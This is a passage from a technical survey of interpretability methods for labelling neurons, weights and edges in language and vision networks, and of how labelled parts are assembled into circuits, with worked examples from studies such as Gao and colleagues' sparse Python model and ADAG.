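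A label can describe a node's activations almost perfectly without explaining how the model uses the node. In Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing strings, a layer-10 attention head writes to a residual channel that is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero outside strings. This pattern holds across the full training data, not only on the task. The researchers call the node cherry-picked and say that not all nodes are this clean. The label "inside a double-quoted string" doesn't specify what the model uses the channel for. The channel's connections show that the model uses it to choose the closing quotation mark. The model might also use it to avoid Python keywords inside text, but testing this would require changing the channel and looking at the model's other predictions.

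The same attention head has a query channel that is useful but doesn't represent a concept. When Gao and colleagues replaced the channel's value with a constant across the training data, the loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token. Setting the head's query to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The channel mostly supplies a fixed number that lets the head work. A labelling program would still find passages where the channel's value is slightly higher than usual, and might label them with a concept that the channel doesn't represent.

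Tigges and colleagues tested the link between description and function more directly. They had a language model predict each neuron's strong activations from its description, then replaced the real values with these predictions. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that such a replacement could repair. Their agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Writing such text is a harder test than recognising existing examples that activate a neuron.

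The practical approach for tracing circuits is to give each node two labels, one for what activates it and one for what its output does. Neither label is enough to determine when a particular connection matters, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also label individual weights.

### Concept lists and vision networks

In vision, a label can come from a fixed list of concepts. Network Dissection, a 2017 method, uses images in which people have outlined objects, materials and other concepts. It compares the area where a unit is strongly active with the outlined area for each concept, and labels the unit with the concept that has the highest intersection over union (IoU).

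Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the scores with six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit that responds to pets is active on the first three. "Pet" has an IoU of 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. If the list doesn't include "pet", the unit is labelled "dog", with a score of 0.67. A list makes scores exact and units easy to compare, but it limits the labels to concepts that someone thought to include, which task-free work is meant to avoid.

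The right level of detail also depends on the network. Cammarata trained versions of one vision network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have separate neurons for specific cars. A list that contains only "car" would fit the small version well but give all the specific car neurons in the larger one the same label.

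Free text avoids these limits, but then a person or a model must decide whether each image fits the description. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) traces a shift in vision research from inspecting images by hand to generating descriptions with CLIP and similar models, and notes doubts about how reliable such descriptions are. Its own method extends newer work in which AI agents propose a label and then test it. Here the agents study neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys using a digital twin, a computer model that predicts how the real neurons respond.

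*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) labels features of a model that takes both images and text. A language model is given up to five of a feature's strongest examples and completes the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". In early results, adding attention heatmaps raised F1 by about 0.2, evidently because a photograph contains many things that could explain an activation and the heatmaps show which part matters. However, the test was easy because the inactive examples were random.

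### Clean on a task, mixed on general data

If the bracket neuron's examples came from a task without semicolons or comments, the label "opening brackets" would get a perfect score. So Gao and colleagues checked the nodes of their string-closing circuit on the full training data. Some nodes kept exactly the same meaning there, and others did not. A label from a task is therefore a hypothesis until someone tests it on general data.

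General data also has limits. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the recent work on neurons, argues that how readable a network looks depends on the data used to examine it. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in new situations, but ordinary text may contain few of them. Neuronpedia's simplified Python is a mild example, because the code has no unfamiliar words and the labels describe what nodes do on that code.

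Another useful check on a label is to change a text's form while keeping its meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) starts with features that fire on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and keeps those whose labels describe content. It then varies script, language and wording to test whether the labels still apply. If a feature labelled "apologies" stops firing when the same apology is written in another alphabet, it needs a narrower label.

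### When strength carries meaning

Detection and fuzzing treat a node as either on or off. Paulo and colleagues defend this for autoencoder features, which are almost always zero, because knowing when one is active explains most of its variation. The argument is weaker for the nodes of a weight-sparse network.

Gao and colleagues tested how much activation strength matters by using the two-level switches described earlier. Each node in a circuit has a low value $\ell$ and a high value $r$. An activation below the midpoint between them becomes $\ell$, and any other activation becomes $r$.

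To find starting values, they tried thresholds a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between the node's lowest and highest activations. For each threshold, they set $\ell$ to the average activation below it and $r$ to the average above it, and kept the pair that did the least harm. During training, a smooth curve gradually sharpened into the two-value step. They then measured the loss on the task and found that many circuits still worked. Among models with equally many nonzero weights, those with more weights in total generally performed better, though the results were noisy.

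The test failed for some nodes that people can understand, such as the nesting-depth channel with its three levels. Some attention key channels increase steadily through a text, which makes the head attend more to recent tokens. Describing these nodes requires a scale as well as a concept.

Passing the test on one task doesn't show that strength is irrelevant elsewhere. Suppose a channel is at 0 outside a list, 1 inside a list and 2 inside a nested list. With $\ell = 0.5$ and $r = 2$, the threshold is 1.25, so 0 and 1 both become 0.5. The model can still distinguish nested lists from flat ones, which is all the bracket task requires, but it can no longer tell a flat list from no list.

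Ignoring strength can also hide the model's mistakes. The real nesting-depth channel holds an average over the preceding text, so its value falls as a list gets longer. Gao and colleagues used this to predict that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. The label "nested list" alone would not have suggested this failure.

### How reliable automated scores are

A node's score can change a lot when only the test changes. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means perfect consistency, and they consider anything below 0.5 poor.

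| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
| Model writing the labels | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.30 and 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Values can be low partly because the features differ little in quality. But on simulation and detection, the ten best features also changed between draws, overlapping about as much as expected by chance. Average scores over all features stayed fairly steady. Automated scores are therefore safer for judging a whole set of labels than for picking individual nodes, which assembling a circuit requires.

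van der Ben and colleagues consider detection the most stable test overall and advise against relying on fuzzing alone. Their result for fuzzing is hard to reconcile with its good agreement with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study, which used other models.

The test items used in fuzzing also had a flaw. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs on GPT-2 features stored by Neuronpedia. In passages that activate a feature, the software marks only the tokens that activate it fairly strongly, 1.9 on average. In the other passages it marks a fixed number of tokens, 3.6 on average. Given this number, a rule can identify most inactive passages by counting marks. Its accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of passage, was 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels. A version that inferred the number from the marks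 scored 90.2% on new features, where the language models scored 84.4%.

The language models don't seem to have relied on this shortcut. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.1 percentage points. The study also didn't show that any published ranking was wrong. A high score on the original items is still weak evidence for a label, because a method could get one without reading the label. On passages cut at random positions, one scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real activations, and almost none when the labels were shuffled, so a better test is possible.

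When a node matters to a circuit, the test is worth repeating with several draws of examples at the natural frequency of activation. It also helps to add near misses, such as brackets in comments, because they are the most likely to show that a plausible label is wrong.

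## Labelling individual connections

Accurate labels for two nodes may not explain the connection between them. For example, in the one-layer language model described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the token "IN" and the score for "utions" as the next token are both easy to label, but the large weight between them never improves a prediction. A useful connection can also do something narrower than the labels at its two ends suggest, or something that neither label mentions.

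For example, the bracket neuron reads channel B, which is high inside comments, with a weight of −4. At most tokens in a comment, the bracket channel A is zero, so the neuron's value is zero with or without this edge. The edge matters only when A is active too. At a bracket in a comment, removing the edge raises the neuron's value from 0 to 6. At a semicolon, it raises the value from 2 to 4. An accurate label for the edge would therefore be "brackets in comments, and semicolons". Someone who knows only the labels "inside a comment" and "opening brackets" might guess the brackets in comments but would have no reason to expect the semicolons.

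*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) raises the same problem for graphs of learned features: "A weighted edge is not yet a readable scientific claim." It explains an edge between two autoencoder features using the transcoder features that link them, provided these already have readable captions and are active on the sentence under study. This gives a plausible account of how one concept leads to another in that sentence, though the paper doesn't present it as the only causal route in the model.

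Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim wanted a label that applies to all text and that a program can check. Lin and colleagues described an early version of the project in April 2026, when the pair were removing randomly chosen nonzero weights, one at a time, from Gao and colleagues' sparse Python model. They then inspected texts on which the removal had larger or smaller effects, and texts that activated the nodes at either end of the weight. They would count a weight as understood if they could write a regular expression or Python function that correctly predicts when it matters. In the later version, a language model writes the functions.

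### Testing when a weight matters

The procedure runs the model twice over general text, once intact and once with a single weight set to zero. At each token position, it measures the KL divergence between the two runs' next-token probabilities. It then keeps the positions with the largest divergences, enough to make up 90% of the total.

A language model reads these passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions. Each function is a test that is true or false at a given position and can look at up to eight tokens on either side. To check a test, the program removes the weight everywhere except where the test is true, and measures the prediction loss. It then does the opposite, restoring the weight only where the test is false. This gives two numbers, called recovery ($r$) and inverse ($v$):

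$$r = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{f} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{full}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{off}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{full}}}, \qquad v = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{full}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{off}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{full}}}$$

CE is the loss. The subscripts stand for the full model, the model with the weight off everywhere, the model with the weight on only where test $f$ is true, and the model with the weight on only where it is false. Recovery is the share of the weight's effect on the loss that the test accounts for, and inverse is the share that the remaining positions account for. A good test has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. The score is the weaker of the two results:

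$$s = \min(r,\; 1 - v)$$

A weight counts as interpretable if its best test has $r \ge 0.75$ and $v \le 0.25$, and is true at no more than half of all positions. The limit on coverage rules out tests that are true almost everywhere, which could otherwise pass whatever the weight, because they restore it almost everywhere. Under this limit, a test that is true at random positions would score at most about 0.5.

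Suppose the edge from channel B goes through this procedure. The full model has a loss of 2.3400, and removing the edge raises it to 2.3410. Brackets in comments account for 0.0009 of the increase and semicolons for 0.0001. The language model proposes the test "an opening bracket with a comment sign earlier on the line", which is true at 0.5% of positions. With the edge restored only there, the loss is 2.3401. With the edge restored everywhere else, it is 2.3409. So

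$$r = 1 - \frac{0.0001}{0.0010} = 0.9, \qquad v = 1 - \frac{0.0009}{0.0010} = 0.1, \qquad s = \min(0.9,\,0.9) = 0.9$$

and the edge passes. The test "a semicolon" would recover only 0.1 and fail.

The simpler test "an opening bracket" would also score 0.9. It restores the edge at brackets in ordinary code too, but the edge has no effect there because B is zero. Including positions where the weight has no effect doesn't lower a test's score, as long as the test stays under the coverage limit. A passing test can therefore be much too broad as a description, so the positions where it is true but the weight has no effect are worth checking.

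Weights with very small effects cause another problem. In the models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied, removing one weight changes the loss by anywhere from about 0.001 to less than 0.000001. At the low end, the denominator is so small that numerical noise can determine the score. A weight can also change the predictions substantially but hardly affect the loss, if it helps at some positions and does as much harm at others. The procedure chooses positions by the change in predictions but scores tests by the change in loss.

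### How many weights have a reliable label

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled weights from four models: the sparse Python model; a sparse model and a dense model from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, both trained on the same short English stories; and Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text. The Python model's training data isn't public, so they used CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code. The model's loss is 2.34 on CodeParrot and 3.70 on the English stories, which suggests that CodeParrot is a reasonable substitute.

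Three rates measure interpretability. The in-sample rate uses the text from which the language model wrote its tests. It is generous because the best of 100 tests may fit that text partly by luck. The held-out rate requires the chosen test to pass on text that the language model never saw. The robust rate also requires confidence that the held-out score is above what an uninterpretable weight would get, so one lucky sample of text isn't enough.

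| Model | Weights | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|
| Python model | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Story model | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Story model | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Dense | 0.4% |

All these percentages are shares of nonzero weights. The study's abstract gives a higher range for the sparse models, 12 to 31%, because it includes weights whose tests generalise to held-out text without meeting the robust rate's extra requirement. An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, also used held-out text and reported 17 to 35% for the sparse models and 5 to 9% for the dense ones. The robust rate is the best of these measures for comparing sparse and dense models because it removes most of what the dense models gained by chance.

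Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored every weight again on ten separate samples of held-out text to see how much chance affects the scores. Stable differences between weights account for about 85 to 90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models, but 47% in Pythia-70m, so whether a Pythia-70m weight appears interpretable depends largely on the sample.

The two story models give the clearest evidence for the effect of sparsity, since they share an architecture and training text. The share of nonzero weights that are robustly interpretable is about six times as high in the sparse model. Longer or more elaborate tests can't explain the difference, because the typical test for both models is two lines and about 160 characters long.

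Part of the difference may come from the size of each weight's effect on the loss. Weights with larger effects are more likely to have a passing test, and the sparse models have far more of them. In a dense model, many weights contribute to the same computation, so removing one may change too little to measure. A low rate therefore doesn't mean that the model's neurons are uninterpretable. Tigges and colleagues found good descriptions for most strong neuron activations in a dense model, and a neuron described this way could still have thousands of input weights with no describable function of their own.

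The rates also depend on which language model writes the tests. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o on the same weights. Pass rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger language models found more passing tests. The four networks ranked in the same order regardless of which language model wrote the tests. More attempts per weight also raised the rates, but for the sparse models the gains levelled off at around 100 attempts. For the dense models, the rates stayed low even with 150 attempts.

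The comparison between networks is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage. This matters because the researchers suggest using the share of interpretable weights to compare architectures, or even as a training target. Such a comparison would be fair only if it used the same language model, number of attempts and kind of text for each architecture. As the researchers point out, weights at zero need no explanation, so the great majority of all parameters in a sparse model are interpretable, but almost all of these are zeros.

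### What the labels add to three examples

One neuron in the Python model fires mainly on numbers, so a description of its activations would be "digits". It has nine nonzero input weights, and the language model wrote a different test for each. Some weights matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit numbers, and others for numbers in general. The neuron's label alone wouldn't distinguish these connections, but the weights' labels show that the neuron combines several narrower detectors. Some of the nine weights affect the loss by less than 0.00001, so their labels are weak evidence.

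A neuron in the sparse story model has 86 nonzero input weights. Before the nonlinear step, its highest values occur at verbs of speaking, such as "announced" and "whispered", and its lowest at "is" and "are". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the 20 weights with the strongest effects on the predictions and found the effects of the other 66 too small to measure. They sorted the 20 by function:

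| Function | Number of weights | Examples of where they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the neuron at verbs of speaking | 6 | "said", "whispered", "shouted" |
| Lower it at nearby words, mostly mental verbs | 3 | "thought", "believed", "thanks" |
| Lower it at modal verbs | 1 | "would", "could" |
| Respond to punctuation | 7 | Commas and full stops between clauses |
| Respond to particular words or phrases | 3 | "as", "called out" |

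The negative weights are the most informative. Mental verbs and verbs of speaking appear in similar sentences, and the network seems to store them in overlapping directions, so some of the neuron's connections have negative weights that keep it from firing at "thought". Someone who looked only at the neuron's strongest activations would see that "thought" is missing, but not that these connections suppress it.

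The scores for these functions vary. The weight for "as" has a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. The model predicts better when this weight is active only at the positions its test selects than when it is active everywhere, so the weight makes predictions somewhat worse elsewhere. The weight for modal verbs has a recovery of only 0.27, well below the pass mark. The researchers include it because its function resembles that of the neighbouring weights, so its label is a reasonable guess rather than a tested result.

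The circuit for closing strings in the Python model shows how much the form of the test matters. One of its weights lowers the probability of a closing quotation mark while the string is still open. A quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string, so a test of the current token alone can't determine when this weight matters. The best such test scored −0.98. A negative score means the test is worse than useless. For example, restoring the weight where the test is true may result in a higher loss than leaving it out altogether. When the test could use the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Because of this result, the researchers allowed the wider window for all weights.

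The same circuit has a neuron for double quotation marks, whose input weights have separate labels for assignments, dictionary entries and multi-line strings. One of these weights has a perfect score of 1.00, but its effect on the loss is no larger than the noise. A useful list of edge labels would therefore show each weight's effect next to its score.

### When a weight matters and what it does

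A test describes when a weight matters but not what the weight computes. For example, "a bracket inside a comment" is a good label for the edge from channel B, but it doesn't show whether the edge switches the neuron on or off. A reader also needs the weight, whose sign shows this, and the labels of the two nodes, which show what information is involved. Together with the test, these show that channel B, a comment channel, suppresses the bracket neuron and that this matters at brackets inside comments.

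The tests are also mostly local. Most check one token, for example whether it is a digit or belongs to a short list. Some also check a neighbouring word, but few involve more than two or three adjacent tokens. The language model can't easily write a Python function for "this phrase refers to a person", and eight tokens aren't always enough to determine whether a string is still open. A weight that depends on such a property would fail even if a person could explain it in one sentence. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore consider their rates a lower bound on what the method could find. The held-out text came from the same source as the text used to write the tests, so the tests may not work on other kinds of text.

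In larger models, looking only at nearby words would probably miss more. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced the activations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a growing share of the influence came from further back. Neurons also affect predictions at later tokens. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time.

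### Labelling pieces of dense weight matrices

Labelling the dense models' weights one at a time isn't worthwhile, because at most 1.5% of them are robustly interpretable. VPD's subcomponents are a more promising unit, because its estimates of which ones are necessary at each token come close to showing when a weight matters. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish whether a subcomponent is necessary from how strongly it responds to its input, because later parts of the network may cancel a strong response.

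The odd-one-out test described earlier checked whether the necessary subcomponents have a consistent meaning. When estimates of necessity below 0.1 were ignored, the subcomponents scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, and better than those of transcoders trained to reproduce the final output. Some subcomponents are easy to interpret. One in an attention layer's query matrix responds to forms of "to be", and one in the key matrix responds to words that often come before them, such as "there". But the automatic labels did not capture the function of two subcomponents that respond to position, just after the first token of a text. Their function was unrelated to the meaning of the words, so it was hard to discover from examples of text.

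*Circuit Insights* instead uses connections to label nodes. One of its two methods, WeightLens, derives a feature's description from the learned weights, without a dataset or a language model to write the label. It matches or outperforms activation-based methods on features that don't depend on context. The other method, CircuitLens, analyses how other components combine to activate a feature. Both could help explain what an edge carries, but neither gives a condition for when a particular edge matters.

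### Automatic descriptions of whole graphs

ADAG automates more of the work than the per-weight method, but it starts from chosen behaviours. A researcher supplies a set of prompts and the outputs to explain. For each prompt, ADAG builds an attribution graph, like the single-prompt graphs of Ameisen and colleagues but with MLP neurons as nodes. A neuron's contribution to the output is its activation multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it:

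$$\alpha = m \cdot \frac{\partial T}{\partial m}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activation and $T$ is the sum of the model's five highest next-token scores. ADAG keeps neurons that contribute more than 0.5% of $T$. It calculates the edge between two neurons in the same way, by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by the later neuron's sensitivity to it.

ADAG then records which input tokens drive each neuron and which possible outputs it raises or lowers. It groups neurons whose records are similar in both respects. If $a$ is the similarity of two neurons' inputs and $b$ the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to zero, their combined similarity in one prompt is

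$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions have a similarity of zero, so they are unlikely to end up in the same group. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 10 to 23% for three standard clustering methods. The researcher still has to choose the number of groups.

Finally, language models write candidate descriptions of each group's inputs and of its effects. Another model predicts the recorded values from each candidate, and ADAG keeps the input description and the effect description whose predictions correlate best with those values. Arora and colleagues compared these with an expert's descriptions of eight hand-made groups, from a circuit that answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For inputs, the language model's average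 score was 0.77 and the expert's was 0.78. For effects, the language model's was 0.81 and the expert's was 0.65. The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because it could submit the best of 20 attempts and another language model did the scoring.

Interventions supported some of the descriptions. In the Dallas example, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group said to promote the first word of a capital's name made the model answer "Texas" instead.

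Arora and colleagues also used ADAG on a prompt that leads Llama to give dangerous medical advice to a user who has lost track of their pills. They traced 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The original prompt produced harmful advice 28% of the time. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, and raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Doubling a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised the rate of harmful advice to 90%. Switching off a group labelled "urgent medication reminders" reduced the rate to zero, but the researchers think this group mainly helps the model to follow instructions, so the result confirms that the group affects the advice but not that its label is correct.

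These descriptions apply to groups of nodes on the chosen prompts. ADAG gives edges numerical values but no labels, and it doesn't search for the conditions under which an edge matters in general text. It can explain a known behaviour in a fairly large dense model. The per-weight method can find functions that researchers weren't looking for, but it has worked well only in small sparse models.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) describe a simpler system in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They give the descriptions of individual nodes directly to a language model, which sorts them into groups. In 97 of 100 prompts about state capitals, it found a group for the intermediate step, the state. The researchers then annotated 1,000 graphs of how a model completes Wikipedia text and had a language model flag the interesting ones for people to review. This brings automatic graph description closer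 to task-free work because nobody had to choose a task for these prompts, although each graph still describes only one completion.

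## Assembling labelled parts into circuits

Labels describe a network's nodes and edges one at a time. To assemble a circuit, a researcher has to find out which nodes and edges work together. One approach is to start at a labelled node and follow its connections. Another is to run the network on many inputs and look for parts that repeatedly matter together.

### Walking the graph

A graph walk begins at a node whose label has proved accurate on general data. The researcher ranks the node's incoming edges, by size in a weight-sparse network or by a measure such as TWERA in a dense one, and reads the labels of the strongest edges' source nodes. An edge fits if the source node's concept, given the sign of the weight, would help produce the later node's concept. The researcher keeps the edges that fit, moves to their source nodes and repeats the process. Following outgoing edges in the same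 way leads to the model's predictions. A branch ends at a token embedding, a logit or a node with a nearly constant value, or when the remaining edges are too weak to matter.

The string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues is small enough to trace from end to end. They found it by pruning on task data, so the trace described here reconstructs how someone might have found it without a task. In their task, a string opens with a parenthesis and a quotation mark, which the model treats as a single token, and the model has to close the string with the matching mark.

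Suppose the researcher starts at the residual channel that is positive inside double-quoted strings and negative inside single-quoted ones. Head 82 in layer 10 writes to this channel. The walk has to follow the head's value, key and query:

- The value comes from channel 460, which is positive at an opening double quote and negative at an opening single quote. A neuron in the first MLP layer computes it from the embeddings of the two tokens, where the branch ends.
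- The key comes from channel 985, which is positive at both kinds of opening quote. Another neuron in the same MLP layer computes it from the same embeddings.
- The query is nearly constant, so this branch ends at once.

In the other direction, a positive output from the head raises the score of the closing double quote, and a negative output raises the score of the closing single quote.

For example, suppose the text has ten tokens. The match between query and key is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at the other nine tokens, so the head gives the opening quote an attention weight of

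$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 9} \approx 0.997$$

If the value is 3 at a double quote, −3 at a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head writes about 2.99 or −2.99. A researcher who followed only the value would miss the key's role in producing this output. If the key were zero everywhere, the head would average over all ten tokens and write only 0.3 or −0.3, and the signal would weaken as the string got longer.

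Only nine of the 41 edges at the circuit's main components belong to the pruned circuit, but some of the others may matter outside the task. With a constant query and only these two neurons, the head would keep attending to the opening quote after the string had closed. On the full training data, however, the channel is near zero outside strings. Other edges probably cause this, and a walk based on general data would need to include them.

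Keeping only edges whose labels fit can also bias the result. The bracket neuron from the opening example also responds to semicolons, but "semicolon" doesn't fit the label "opening bracket", so a strict walk would drop that connection and make the wrong label look correct. It is safer to keep a strong edge that doesn't fit and mark it as unexplained.

### When a walk keeps branching

Gao and colleagues' circuit for counting nested brackets is much harder to trace. Three residual channels mark an opening bracket, and a value channel in a layer-2 attention head adds them up. This head attends about equally to all earlier tokens, so it writes an average to channel 1249, which represents nesting depth. A layer-4 head reads the depth through its query. It has a strong attention sink, so it attends to almost nothing until the depth is large enough. Once it is, the head writes to channel 1079,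 which makes the model close two brackets instead of one.

This description uses six channels, but the full circuit also includes 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7. Together, these nodes have about 1,500 edges. The number of paths grows quickly even if most edges fail the label test. With five plausible edges at each node, there are 625 possible paths after four steps.

Many of the extra paths duplicate others. Layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, nearly in proportion to what layer 2 writes there. Setting layer 3's contribution to zero raised the loss on general code by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a multiple of layer 2's contribution (plus a constant) raised the loss by only 0.0007. Gao and colleagues therefore left layer 3 out of the description and strengthened layer 2's contribution to compensate. Since this test needs no task data, someone walking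 the graph could use it to merge duplicate branches. But Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling nodes too freely can hide superposition.

Circuits can also be hard to follow because they move information between tokens. In the circuit that tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string, a layer-4 head first copies the variable's name to the token where the variable gets its value. When the name appears again later, a layer-6 head uses it to find that token and retrieve the type. To follow this circuit, a researcher has to move between token positions twice and notice that the copied name serves as an address. A label such as "the word current" would be accurate but wouldn't explain why the model copies the word.

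### Circuits recovered blind

Dunefsky and colleagues ran nine case studies that come closest to a blind test of graph walking. They picked random transcoder features in the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and tried to work out what activated each one without reading any text. They could use the weights freely, and they could compute activations and circuits on real prompts as long as they kept the tokens hidden and referred to them only by number.

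Their algorithm starts at the chosen feature on one prompt, finds the earlier features that contribute most to it, and repeats the search from each of those, keeping only the strongest contributors at each step. Some contributions come from other tokens through attention. If a later feature has encoder vector $e$, token $s$ contributes to it at token $t$ through one head by

$$a_{ts}\,\big(W_{OV}^\top e\big)\cdot x_s$$

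where $a_{ts}$ is the attention weight, $x_s$ is the residual stream at token $s$, and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that determines what the head carries. To interpret the features at the end of a path, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied their encoder vectors by the model's token embeddings. This shows how strongly each word in the vocabulary would activate a feature directly.

In a study by Dunefsky and colleagues, the chosen feature fired at token 37 of a hidden prompt. The features that contributed to it from token 37 itself responded to semicolons. One at token 36 responded to years such as 1973 and 1967, one at token 35 to surnames, and one at token 31 to an opening parenthesis. A second prompt gave a similar pattern, along with a feature for words such as "Retrieved" and "Springer". The researchers guessed that the chosen feature detects semicolons in academic citations. When they looked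 at the text that activated it most strongly, the examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

This is good evidence that someone can assemble labelled parts correctly before seeing what they respond to. Working blind also prevents researchers from keeping only the paths that support an explanation they already have. But most features in the first layer respond to a single token, so the active ones can reveal much of the hidden prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore barred themselves from using first-layer activations in six of the studies. The method also treats attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the head attended to the surname. The recovered circuit ends at the feature, so it explains what activates the feature but not what the model does with it.

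An earlier precedent comes from image networks. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), Cammarata and others extracted simple curve features from their weights in 2020 and 2021, and described how the networks build more complex features from simpler ones. In weight-sparse transformers, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim label some weights that belong to no known circuit, but they don't assemble them into new circuits. No published study seems to have recovered a complete circuit in a language model, from tokens to predictions, without using task data or seeing the text. Gao and colleagues' proposal therefore remains untested in the networks they made it for.

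### Splitting a dataset by mechanism

A researcher can also start from data and use differences inside the model to guide the search for circuits. Rai and colleagues call their version data-driven circuit discovery. It adds a step to the usual procedure by first dividing the prompts into groups that the model seems to process with similar mechanisms. It then finds a separate circuit for each group.

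The program calculates how much every edge contributes to the model's answer on each prompt, then keeps the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total contribution. For example, if four edges account for 50%, 30%, 19.5% and 0.5%, it keeps the first three and records the prompt as (1, 1, 1, 0). Real records have about 10,000 entries for GPT-2 and a million for Llama-3.1-8B. The program compresses each record to 20 numbers and groups similar prompts using k-means, a standard clustering method.

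Rai and colleagues tested this on mixtures of 1,000 prompts. One mixture for GPT-2 combined two tasks, indirect object identification and completing repeated sequences, with three variants of each. The program found seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. The circuits for the sequence groups reproduced the model's behaviour on sequences but had faithfulness near zero on almost all the indirect-object prompts, and the circuits for the indirect-object groups showed the reverse. When the researchers divided the prompts at random instead, every circuit worked on both tasks.

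Differences within a task were harder to find. The program mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs mentioned earlier, where neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. All of the indirect-object prompts and 87 to 99% of the prompts about objects in boxes fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with an expected 50% for random groups. In four of the seven pairs, the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants, and in a fifth pair they did so more weakly. Random groups showed some specialisation in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the program's groups were not consistently better than random ones.

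The groups can also reflect the form of the prompts. Two of the seven groups in the GPT-2 mixture consisted mainly of prompts with single letters in place of people's names. Only one of the two circuits worked best on such prompts, so the other group may not correspond to a separate mechanism. As in the Pythia copying experiments, circuits with different edges can share a mechanism, so a program that groups prompts by their edges could split one mechanism into several. Rai and colleagues therefore treat their groups as hypotheses.

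The clustering needs no task labels, but the prompts still come from chosen tasks, and the contribution scores depend on a right and a wrong answer for each prompt. When the prompts mixed variants of a single task, the researchers also set the number of groups to the number of variants, because the automatic choice produced too many groups. Using the method on ordinary text would require replacing the right and wrong answers with something else, such as the sum of top next-token scores that ADAG uses.

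### Giving each node a role

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *S3martCirc*, select nodes and label them at the same time. They label each selected node either passthrough, if it moves information with little change, or functional, if it transforms the information. They give every attention head and MLP neuron three probabilities, which should add up to 1, for being unimportant, passthrough or functional.

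Training alternates between two steps. One step adjusts the numbers so that the model still gives the right answers, and predictions close to its original ones, with the unimportant nodes masked. A penalty keeps the circuit small. The other step assigns a role to each remaining node by comparing its input $X$ with its output $Y$:

$$\mathrm{FI}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{Sim}(X) - \mathrm{Sim}(Y)\rVert_F}{\lVert \mathrm{Sim}(X)\rVert_F}$$

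$\mathrm{Sim}$ is a table of the cosine similarities between every pair of token vectors. Suppose a text has two tokens, and their similarity is 0.4 before a node and 0.3 after it. The node's score is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If the similarity after the node is −0.4 instead, the score is 0.8/0.4 = 2. The training objective favours the passthrough role for scores below 1 and the functional role for scores above 1.

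The measure works on any text, but it can be misleading. A neuron produces one number per token, and the cosine similarity between two numbers depends only on their signs. A neuron that goes from 0.1 to 10 at a bracket would therefore get the same score as one that stays at 0.1. A head that copies each token's vector unchanged to the next position could also look functional, because it changes which positions resemble each other.

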